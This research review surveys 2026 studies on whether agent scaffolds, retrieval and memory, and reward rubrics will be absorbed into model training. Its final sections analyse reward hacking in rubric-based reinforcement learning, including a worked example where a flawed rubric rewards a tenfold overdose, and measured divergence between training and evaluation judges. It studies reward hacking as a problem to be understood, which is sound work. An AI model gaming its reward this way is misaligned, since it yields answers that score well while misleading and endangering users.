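More search tasks don't necessarily prevent overfitting. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, found that Lin and colleagues' method scored 63.0% after searching on 80 tasks but 57.7% after searching on 200. They attribute this to repetitive and unhelpful evidence. Their own method ranks the evidence, tries edits based on different amounts of it and drops the weaker versions early. Its score rose from 64.3% with 40 tasks to 68.3% with 200. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Compass*,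 instead forbid edits that mention a particular task or react to words found only in certain tasks. Their search raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified from 54% to 66% in five rounds.

Search did much better in Wang and colleagues' tests on long games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar visual games without explaining the rules or the goal. With Claude Opus 4.8, an agent that could rewrite its scaffold as it played scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 for one that could only refine its play within the same limit on actions. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing successive frames, and these helped more than notes alone. However, each scaffold served a single game, so this is closer to learning during a task than to designing a reusable scaffold.

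### One model in different scaffolds

The choice of scaffold still affects performance quite a lot, which suggests that models have not absorbed most of what scaffolds do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the choice of scaffold changed scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of model (29.4 points).

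Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison, in *Harness-Bench*. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general office and software tasks, and used programs to check the finished work. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in the Goose scaffold to 65.1 in OpenCode.

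Part of Qwen's problem was a mismatch in tools. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, nearly always to read a file. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, but Goose requires the model to use shell commands, which other models managed to do. A large gap between scaffolds can therefore come from habits the model learned in training rather than from one scaffold doing more of the task. More elaborate runs don't reliably help either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a scaffold called Nanobot cost almost three times as much per task as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

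It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). But GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, varied by about 9 percentage points in the share of tasks it completed in full. They ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so some of these differences are noise.

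*ShellBench* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Among 18 models tested in the same five scaffolds, the median gap between scaffolds was 8.3 points for a given model, and the median gap between models was 47.9 points within a given scaffold. For the five highest-scoring models, the median gap was 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 points between models. The gap between models is not very informative, because models chosen for their high scores will have similar scores. But the gap between scaffolds was no smaller than for all 18 models, so these results don't suggest that scaffolds matter less to the best models.

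But very weak models may gain little from a better scaffold. Tian and colleagues ran their search on three other small models whose delivered plans initially scored 0.13 to 0.17, and none improved measurably. Yang and colleagues found that the more capable of their small models gained more from search. The benefit may be largest for models that can do each step of a job but can't reliably put the steps together. The studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so this pattern is tentative.

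Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ in token use. *A^2E* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in nine scaffolds. On a web-research benchmark, success rates were fairly similar, but token use varied nearly tenfold. Reducing token use is a reason to keep improving a scaffold, but an evaluation that counts only solved tasks would not measure it.

### A part can disappear while the scaffold grows

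The context resets, Claude Code's rules about comments and the additions that Qwen3.5-9B absorbed all became unnecessary, but this doesn't imply that scaffolds as a whole are shrinking. A 2025 prediction that Claude Code's system prompt would shrink by more than half by the end of 2026 would have been right for the newest models, while a prediction that Claude Code would have fewer tools would have been wrong.

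Search tends to make scaffolds bigger. Lin and colleagues' search began with a single shell tool and added hundreds of lines of code, a memory file and a longer prompt. Search can also add parts that do nothing. Tian and colleagues' search accepted an edit that turned on a self-check whose instruction file didn't exist, and another that removed a limit on repeating the same call. People can read such code, but someone has to review it to catch these problems.

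Scaffolds may also last because they help cheaper models. Yang and colleagues' search improved small models significantly in 16 of 21 combinations of task and model, and in seven of them it closed the gap to a large model. If a company can get the same work from a small model at a tenth of the price, it may keep instructions that the best models no longer need. Most companies could then still be using scaffolds after the strongest model has absorbed them.

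Some scaffold code also manages costs that a model can't reduce through better judgement. Claude's API doesn't carry over earlier turns, so the scaffold has to send the whole history with each request. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, but only if the beginning of the request hasn't changed. Its engineers therefore put fixed instructions first and add updates at the end.

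Search and absorption can also form a cycle. Search finds a useful addition to the scaffold, the agent completes tasks with it, and training the model on those runs makes the addition unnecessary. Developers who control a model's weights can do every step, but companies that rent a model usually can't train it, so their scaffolds will probably keep more of what search adds.

### Rating agent scaffolds on the eight predictors

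| Predictor | Situation in late 2026 | Favours learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Programs can score much coding and planning work, but not the quality of permission rules or the user's experience | Mostly |
| Path for credit | Logs help to locate a failure, but searches are poor at predicting what an edit will break | Partly |
| Data | Agents can generate new runs, but long tasks are expensive and more tasks have sometimes made search worse | Partly |
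| Number of uses | Popular agents run constantly, while a custom agent may not repay a search before the next model arrives | Depends on the agent |
| Gap at equal compute | Search lost to extra attempts on Terminal-Bench and won on long games | Mixed |
| Compensates for a model's weakness | True of many instructions and workarounds, but not of the control loop or permissions | Yes for some parts |
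| Outside dependence | Developers can change prompts freely, but tools connect to other software | Mostly |
| Tolerable failures | An agent can retry a failed task, but can't always undo a harmful action | Depends on the action |

These ratings vary so much between parts that a single probability for "scaffolds will be learned" would be hard to interpret. Models are most likely to absorb workarounds that correct one model's habit, which the next model may make unnecessary within months. Search is more useful for specialized tools and task-specific lessons, particularly for small models and unfamiliar jobs, but a new model can make those obsolete too.

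## Will models take over retrieval and memory?

Models now make many of the decisions about what to look up and what to remember, but most of the information is still stored outside their weights. Tian and colleagues' web-browsing results suggest that it is hard to train a model to replace the parts that control what it sees.

### The standard retrieval pipeline

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. A standard pipeline cuts documents into chunks, then uses an embedding model to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. These vectors go into an index. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector q, and software looks for chunks whose vectors d point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

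$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Many pipelines also rank chunks by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard formula for this, gives more weight to rare words. A reranker then reorders the best candidates, and code puts the top few in the prompt.

| Step | Already learned | Still chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Cut documents into chunks | Usually nothing | Length and boundaries |
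| Turn chunks into vectors | The embedding model | Which text to embed |
| Search | Nothing beyond the vectors | Similarity measure, keyword formula, type of index |
| Rerank | The reranker | Number of candidates |
| Insert into the prompt | Usually nothing | Number of chunks, order and format |

These choices can limit the whole system. *KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, describes a search agent tested on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about roughly 100,000 web documents. Following the benchmark's usual setup, Databricks indexed only the first 512 tokens of each document. Those tokens contained 86.5% of the evidence, so the agent could not find the other 13.5%. The agent performed about as well with 10 documents per search as with 20, but much worse with 40, because a single search then filled most of its context.

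### Very long contexts

A developer could skip retrieval and put every document in the context. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), using 162 safety questions about three manufacturing machines. Two small GPT-5.4 models answered 73.1% correctly with all the manuals in context and 65.4% with vector search. Including the manuals, which came to about 248,000 tokens, cost an average of $0.118 per question, compared with $0.0045 for vector search. Each additional correct answer therefore cost about $1.48. That may be a good price for advice about a robot's emergency stop, but not for routine questions.

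This calculation probably overstates the cost for a busy service, because it uses the full price each time the model rereads the same manuals. If cached text cost a tenth as much, as it does with Claude, the larger model's cost would fall from about 19 cents to 2 cents per question. Vector search with the same model was still cheaper, at 0.7 cents.

Long contexts become less practical as the collection grows. In *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026), answering a question took 4.6 seconds with 5,000 facts in context, compared with about 0.2 seconds when software retrieved only the ten most relevant. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues measured three open models and found that generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

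Belcak and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol long documents as files, which the models could search and read in parts. Across seven benchmarks, the models scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than they did with the full text in context. Some documents were too long for Opus 4.5's context window, which probably explains part of its largest gains. The results still suggest that Hamilton and colleagues' vector search lost partly because it had only one chance to find the right passage. An agent can search again, though the models in this test were also much stronger.

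### Training the search tool

Another option is to train the search tool along with the model that uses it. In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) first estimated how much agents could gain from better search. When they moved documents containing the correct answer to the top of the results, a 7-billion-parameter agent's average score rose by 14.7% and a 3-billion-parameter agent's by 26.8%.

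Training a ranker to get these gains is hard because each ranking affects what the agent searches for next. Suppose a developer wants to compare five rankings at each of four searches, starting from five attempts at a question. Following every branch would take 5 × 5⁴ = 3,125 runs. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by grouping similar queries from different attempts and comparing the rankings within each group. They rewarded the ranker for putting a document with the answer near the top, and often for the agent's final answer too.

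The 7-billion-parameter agent, trained together with its ranker, scored 0.568 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. This was 6.6% better than Search-R1, an earlier search agent with a fixed search tool. However, the agent scored 0.546 without a ranker and 0.553 with one trained separately, so training the two together added only 0.015.

Zeng and colleagues trained only the ranker and kept the embedding model fixed. *Agentic-R* (2026) alternates between training the embedding model and training the agent. But changing the embedding model usually requires recomputing every document's vector, so each user of the model would have to rebuild their index. A good agent may also not need a search tool made for it. When Databricks replaced its agent's embedding model with another of similar quality, the agent's score on BrowseComp-Plus fell only from 0.570 to 0.568.

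### Training the model to search

Training only the agent is simpler. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) taught models to write search queries between special markers while reasoning. Software runs each search like any other tool call. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the correct one, so nobody has to label good queries. The loss excludes the retrieved text so that the model doesn't learn to reproduce the documents. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41% higher than RAG baselines, and a 3-billion-parameter model scored 20% higher.

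*GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search engine with shell commands, mainly a fast version of grep, a decades-old program that finds lines containing a given piece of text. Training the agent with reinforcement learning alone was unstable because it wrote commands that returned far too much text. The agent was therefore first trained to imitate 10,000 example searches constructed by a larger model with access to the answers. The average score was 0.32 with reinforcement learning alone, 0.38 with imitation alone and 0.52 with both.

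The next table compares this agent with Search-R1 agents built on the same 9-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks, and the costs are for searching 21 million Wikipedia passages.

| | Shell commands | Large embedding model | Small embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.523 | 0.495 | 0.470 |
| Score on PopQA | 0.486 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| Seconds per question | 7.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
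| Memory for searching | 16.8 GB | 221 GB | 70 GB |
| Preparation | 21 minutes on ordinary processors | 62.4 GPU-hours | 3.2 GPU-hours |

Vector search was faster per question because the shell agent reasoned for longer. Vector search also did better on PopQA, a set of single-fact questions, where a missing accent in a name could cause an exact match to fail. The shell agent used an index too. Salemi and colleagues built a list of which passages contain each word, which cut its average search from 5.39 seconds to 0.07.

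Training can reduce costs as well as improve answers. Databricks trained an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and raised its average on six search benchmarks from 52.6 to 58.9. The trained model cost less per question than the original because it needed fewer steps.

### Why Claude Code doesn't use a vector index

Early versions of Claude Code used a standard vector index. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview, developer Boris Cherny explains that the team switched to ordinary tools that find files by name and text by pattern. He says the new approach beat every alternative "by a lot", but that the judgement was "mostly vibes", with some internal benchmarks. His other reasons were that an index gets out of date as code changes and that storing it creates a security risk. The new approach did use more time and tokens.

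Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) gives the example of an outdated index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier. But it also says that searching a billion lines for a vague pattern would overflow the context. For large projects, Anthropic recommends language servers, which are programs that track where code defines and uses each name. So Claude Code works without a vector index, but large projects still benefit from another hand-designed tool that does part of the same job.

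*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic comparison of grep and vector search, using 116 questions about long conversations and ten combinations of model and scaffold. When results went straight into the context, grep scored higher in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When results went into a file that the agent had to open, vector search scored higher in five of the ten. This change alone cut the grep score of Codex with GPT-5.4 from 93.1% to 55.2%. One of the four scaffolds began every question with 15 vector search results, so its grep scores don't measure grep alone.

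Grep works well on code and personal conversations because they contain many distinctive words. jxnl.co's *why grep beat embeddings in our swe bench agent lessons from augment* (2025) warns that grep-style search does worse on ordinary prose and very large codebases, and is slower and more expensive than looking up vectors. But a good scaffold can reduce the cost. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) reports running GPT-5 with BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus for $94.90, compared with $400.40 for an earlier agent that used the same model and ranking formula.

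### Compaction

How well compaction works depends heavily on the model that writes the summaries. Anthropic tested three models on BrowseComp with the same compaction setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic presents this as progress in choosing what to remember, but the newer models are probably better at searching too.

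Databricks separated the two skills by having one model search and another write the summaries. These are the scores on BrowseComp-Plus for GLM 4.5 Air before and after reinforcement learning on that kind of task:

| | Untrained model summarizes | Trained model summarizes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model searches | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Trained model searches | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Better summaries account for most of the improvement. Databricks gave the model no examples of good summaries and rewarded it only for the final result. Without compaction, the trained agent scored 0.389.

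OpenAI has also built the skill of compaction into a product. It describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows through compaction" (quoted in McAteer, 2026, *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*). People still set the length at which both Codex and Databricks' agent compact. For Databricks' agent, that length was 150,000 characters in its training data for BrowseComp-Plus.

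The exact context length may not matter much for strong models. Belcak and colleagues limited contexts to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens on six benchmarks of long tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each lost more than two points in at most five of 22 configurations. Even when Opus 4.5 had to summarize its history after every action, it solved 70.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with its full history. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%.

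But a summary of limited length must eventually lose information. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent that flips a coin many times and later has to report one particular result. Once the list of results became too long for the summary, even a perfect summarizer would lose some of them. A scaffold could solve this by saving every message and letting the agent search them, but then memory would depend on retrieval again.

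### Notes that models write

Some agents can also keep notes in files. A memory folder raised Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic compared the notes of two models after 14,000 steps of a Pokémon game. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two nearly identical notes about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges. The scaffold supplied both models with a folder, but the newer model used it much better. Since the newer model was probably better at the game in general, the badges don't show how much the notes helped.

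A more engineered memory can still save tokens. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) describes a system that retrieves stored facts and a few of the original messages. The system answered 79.7% of open-domain questions correctly using about 960 tokens of retrieved text, while standard RAG answered 80.3% using about 1,460.

### What the weights can't replace

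Even a model that searches very well needs documents to search. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), also from Databricks, tests models on 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins. Leading models answered less than 5% of the questions from their weights alone, and agents with access to the documents averaged 34.1%. The bulletins are public, so some may have been in the models' training data, but a company's private files or a price that changed this morning could not have been.

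A document store can also record details about each document, such as its date, its origin and who may read it. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant about a colleague's salary. The search software can exclude files the employee isn't allowed to open, so the model never receives the answer. If the company had instead trained the model on all its files, the model might reveal the salary to anyone, and file permissions couldn't prevent it. A stored passage also lets the user check the source of an answer, whereas a model working from memory can cite a source that doesn't support its answer.

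A folder of files with dates and permissions could hold the same information without 1,000-character chunks or a vector index, and an AI system could organize it. But organizing documents well seems to help any kind of search. In *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026), giving agents each document's hierarchical structure improved accuracy by 2–25% with grep and 6–35% with vector search.

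### Three jobs, rated separately

Each entry begins with whether the predictor favours learning.

| Predictor | Deciding what to look up | Search tool and index | Compaction and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Mostly: many final answers are easy to check | Partly: a correct answer doesn't show which document helped | Partly: a lost detail may matter only much later |
| Path for credit | Mostly: reinforcement learning can reward whole attempts | Partly: each ranking changes later searches | Mostly: the final result can also reward the summaries |
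| Data | Yes: agents can generate questions and searches | Partly: private collections have few labelled searches | Mostly: long tasks supply examples but are expensive |
| Number of uses | Yes: agents search constantly | Depends on the size of the service | Yes: every long task needs it |
| Gap at equal compute | Yes: trained agents beat untrained ones of the same size | Mixed: shell search was more accurate on average, vector search faster | Yes: trained summaries clearly won in Databricks' test |
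| Compensates for a model's weakness | Yes: fixed search steps make up for poor judgement | Partly: good agents need less help with ranking but still need documents | Partly: long contexts cost more even for a model that uses them well |
| Outside dependence | Yes: the model can change its queries freely | No: a new embedding model means a new index | Mostly: few other systems read the summaries |
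| Tolerable failures | Mostly: the agent can search again | Depends: a missed page is minor, a leaked private file is not | Depends: a forgotten instruction can lead to a harmful action |

The written instructions for compaction will probably disappear next, because developers can already train models to write the summaries. Whether the vector index will disappear is harder to predict. Agents with simple search tools can often do without one, but an index is still useful for large collections of ordinary prose and for services that need fast answers.

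## Can reward functions and scoring rubrics be learned?

Search-R1 could learn to search because a program compared its final answers with correct ones. Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers need another way to score attempts during reinforcement learning. Language models can now write much of the scoring rule. But the best-documented systems all keep some standard fixed during training, and results usually get worse when researchers remove it.

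### From formulas to reward models and back

Engineers wrote the first reward functions by hand, as formulas. For a simulated robot learning to run, the goal might be forward speed. The engineer would add terms for staying upright or moving smoothly, because the goal alone often gives too little guidance. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a robot-hand task on which training on the task score alone gave a result of 0.03, while training on an expert's more detailed reward gave 11.41.

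Nobody could write such a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models turned to learned reward models. People compare two answers to the same request, and a network learns to give each answer a score r so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

matches their choices. If a scores 2 points more than b, the network predicts that people will prefer a about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then uses r as the reward.

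Reward models of this kind need many comparisons and, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tend to favour superficial features such as length and formatting. Doing well on comparisons also doesn't guarantee that they work well as rewards. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested a leading reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, a test of ranking good answers above worse ones. The language model they trained with it averaged 59.7% on twelve benchmarks, while models trained with various kinds of rubric averaged 66.7% to 69.3%.

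For mathematics and code, developers went back from learned reward models to hand-written rules. A checker compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the program against a set of tests. This takes little compute and is much harder to fool than a reward model. A forecaster who expected the reward to become steadily more learned would therefore have been wrong.

Checkers can't score medical advice or an essay, so developers turned to rubrics. A rubric's criteria are readable text, but a trained language model decides whether an answer meets them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that rubrics can also help where a checker exists, because a checker that scores only the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning.

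### Language models that write reward code

In robotics, language models now write some of the reward formulas. The best-known system is Eureka, which Nvidia introduced in 2023. Eureka gives a language model the simulator's source code and prompts it to write a batch of reward functions in Python (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*). It trains a robot controller with each one, keeps the best, and gives the model a summary of how each term of the reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on most of the tasks it was tested on.

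RF-Agent replaces this step-by-step improvement with tree search, the method AFlow applied to agent workflows. It returns to reward functions that scored well or that it has rarely built on, and prompts the model to change a term, adjust the weights, use parts of other high-scoring rewards or try something different.

Gao and colleagues gave RF-Agent and Eureka the same number of attempts and scored them on a scale where 0 matches training on the task score alone and 1 matches training on the expert's reward. With GPT-4o writing the code, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 on seven tasks and Eureka averaged 2.00. But one task, opening a cabinet, inflates both averages. The expert's reward barely improved on the task score there, reaching 0.11 compared with 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as nearly 11 times the expert's improvement. Without that task, RF-Agent would average about 1.34 and Eureka about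 1.19.

Both systems perform design search, choosing between candidates using a task score that people defined. Cardenoso and Caarls tried to remove the need for that score with LEARN-Opt, in which a language model generates the success metrics from a written description of the system and the goal. LEARN-Opt matched or beat Eureka in their experiments, but the average candidate failed, so they needed several runs to find a good candidate.

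RF-Agent tested up to 80 reward functions on the simpler tasks and 512 on the harder ones, each with its own training run. That many runs are feasible for simulated robots but would take an enormous amount of compute for a large language model, so researchers need a way to evaluate rubrics with less compute.

### Rubrics written by a language model

A rubric usually becomes a reward through a weighted average:

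$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. An automatic checker is the special case with one criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers set the weight for each label by hand. In the version that worked best, a judge model read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which made those weights unnecessary. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well.

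They also compared sources of rubrics on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written ones. When the model wrote rubrics without seeing reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. A judge with reference answers but no rubric gave 31.7%, and a judge with neither gave 23.9%. The language model could therefore replace the people who wrote the criteria, but part of the benefit came from the reference answers.

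A small model can learn to write rubrics. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to write rubrics for 19,000 writing prompts in several steps, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce such rubrics directly for new requests.

### How a wrong answer can get full marks

Suppose a question asks how much of an invented medicine to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 300 milligrams in total, and the syrup contains 30 milligrams per millilitre. The correct amount is therefore 10 millilitres. The rubric has three criteria with equal weight:

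1. The answer gives an amount in millilitres.
2. The answer shows a calculation.
3. The answer recommends checking with a pharmacist.

One answer works out the 300 milligrams correctly, divides by 30, gets 100 millilitres by mistake and recommends a pharmacist. It scores 1, although following it would give the child ten times the right dose. Another answer gives only the correct dose, "10 millilitres", and scores 1/3.

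Most rubric systems train with a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage, A, is positive. A is the answer's reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model produces two overdose answers with a reward of 1 each and two correct answers with a reward of 1/3 each, the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 1/3. A is then +1 for the overdose answers and −1 for the correct ones, so training makes the model give the overdose more often.

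Changing the first criterion to "gives 10 millilitres" would not be enough, because the wrong answer would still meet two criteria and the short correct one only one. The correct answer would score higher only if the first criterion weighed more than the other two combined. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Rubrics on Trial*, in which a wrong answer outscores "Canberra" by meeting two criteria about style.

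This is reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* (2026) describes as raising an imperfect reward while the true objective gets worse. It doesn't require the model to intend anything, because training reinforces whatever scores well. (Whether models also come to aim at pleasing their graders is a separate question.)

Faults like these are hard to spot by reading a rubric. Yang, Pan and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics and asked a language model which version was better. On HealthBench, the model chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy them.

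### Reward hacking in long training runs

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) measured reward hacking by grading the same answers with two judges. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, eventually to 72%. If GPT-4o-mini had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have moved in the same direction.

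The researchers reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. With half of the criteria ignored, the stronger judge's score on science questions still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when none were ignored.

A better training judge also helps, but it can't fix a bad rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models to check criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

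Even with the stronger judge, the trained model's answers were worse overall than the original model's when assessed without rubrics. Three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, probably because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. This probably encouraged the model to add material, though their evidence for that is correlational. The judges without rubrics were also language models, so human readers might have been less critical.

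### Training the rubric writer and the model together

With a fixed rubric, the model also stops learning once every answer meets every criterion, because all the rewards are then equal and the advantage A is zero. A rubric writer trained alongside the model can add criteria that some of the model's answers meet and others don't. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that switches to training the rubric writer when too many answers receive nearly the same reward.

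In EvoLM, a single 8-billion-parameter model does both jobs, switching every 50 steps. First it answers questions and learns from the scores of a small judge that follows its rubrics. Then it writes rubrics for pairs of answers, one recent and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. The reward for a rubric is

$$0.7\,[J(\text{recent}) - J(\text{earlier})] + 0.3F$$

where J is the judge's score and F is 1 if the rubric is in the right format. The system needs no human labels because it assumes that recent answers are better.

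EvoLM's criteria became more specific over time. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on giving the correct maximum area, 144. This lets a small judge check an answer without solving the problem. But if the rubric writer gets the problem wrong, the judge will penalize correct answers.

The trained model averaged 69.3% on the twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% when an untrained copy of the same model wrote the rubrics and 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. EvoLM's average ranged from 67.9% to 69.3% depending on how often it switched between its two jobs, so its 1.8-point lead over the result with the untrained copy's rubrics is only slightly larger than the 1.4-point effect of that one setting.

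*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model to write both the answers and the grading criteria, with eight answers and four sets of new criteria for each question. A frozen copy of the original model removes invalid criteria, and a larger frozen model grades the answers. Criteria earn more reward if they give the answers different scores and if the other sets of criteria rank the answers similarly.

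Guan and colleagues tested whether this process still needs expert-written rubrics as a starting point. They trained Qwen3-8B in four ways and averaged three training runs for each:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fixed, written by the model | 38.89 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 41.83 |
| Evolving from expert rubrics | 44.64 |
| Evolving from the model's own rubrics | 45.13 |

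Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 500 test cases using HealthBench's own criteria. It was not used in training, and its developer made neither the trained model nor the training grader, so the gains are unlikely to come only from quirks of that grader.

The 0.49-point difference between the two evolving versions is too small to show that model-written rubrics are the better starting point. The three runs behind the 45.13 score had a standard deviation of 0.71. If the other version varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be 0.71 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.58, which is larger than the difference. The gains over fixed rubrics are several times larger than that difference. Physicians had also written the criteria that Claude applied, so the test still involved experts.

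A small human evaluation gave weaker support. Three annotators compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred EvoRubric to a system with a separate, untrained rubric writer on 42% of prompts and preferred the other system on 28%. The two systems were almost even on factual correctness.

### What happens without an anchor

A learned reward needs a training signal. If a second model provides it by scoring the rubrics, developers need a way to check that model's scores, and a third model's scores would need checking too. Developers stop this regress by keeping an anchor, a standard that doesn't change in response to the training. The anchor can be a learned model, as long as it stays frozen.

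*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how much an anchor matters. Its rubric writer normally earns rewards for writing rubrics that resemble reference rubrics and that help the model revise its answers to score higher on those reference rubrics. Another version removes the reference rubrics and measures improvement with the writer's own rubrics. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate a stronger model's answers before reinforcement learning.

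| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| Learned rubrics with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| Learned rubrics without the anchor | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the anchor, the model still improved a lot on HealthBench, whose easier cases supplied the training questions, but it did worse on another medical test and two general ones than before reinforcement learning. Fixed reference rubrics led to similar losses, so an anchor alone didn't prevent them. Only the system with both an anchor and changing rubrics did well on all four tests. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same judge for training and testing, so these results need replication.

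The next table gives the main anchors and what happened when researchers removed or weakened them.

| System | What stays fixed | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka and RF-Agent | A task score defined by people | LEARN-Opt did well at its best, but its average candidate failed |
| Rubrics as Rewards | Reference answers and the judge | Without reference answers, the HealthBench score fell from 35.9% to 32.0% |
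| EvoLM | The judge, the format check and the assumption that recent answers are better | Without the format reward, valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23% |
| EvoRubric | The first rubrics, the validity checker and the grader | Without the validity checker, invalid criteria rose from 5% to 39% |
| EvoRubrics | Reference rubrics and the judge | Without reference rubrics, scores fell on all four tests |

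Other systems use different anchors. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a system that needs no outside judge but starts from a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's mistakes while preserving what the first rubric was meant to require. Li and colleagues also list RLCER, which relies on questions with known correct answers, and Rubric-ARM, which relies on labelled preferences.

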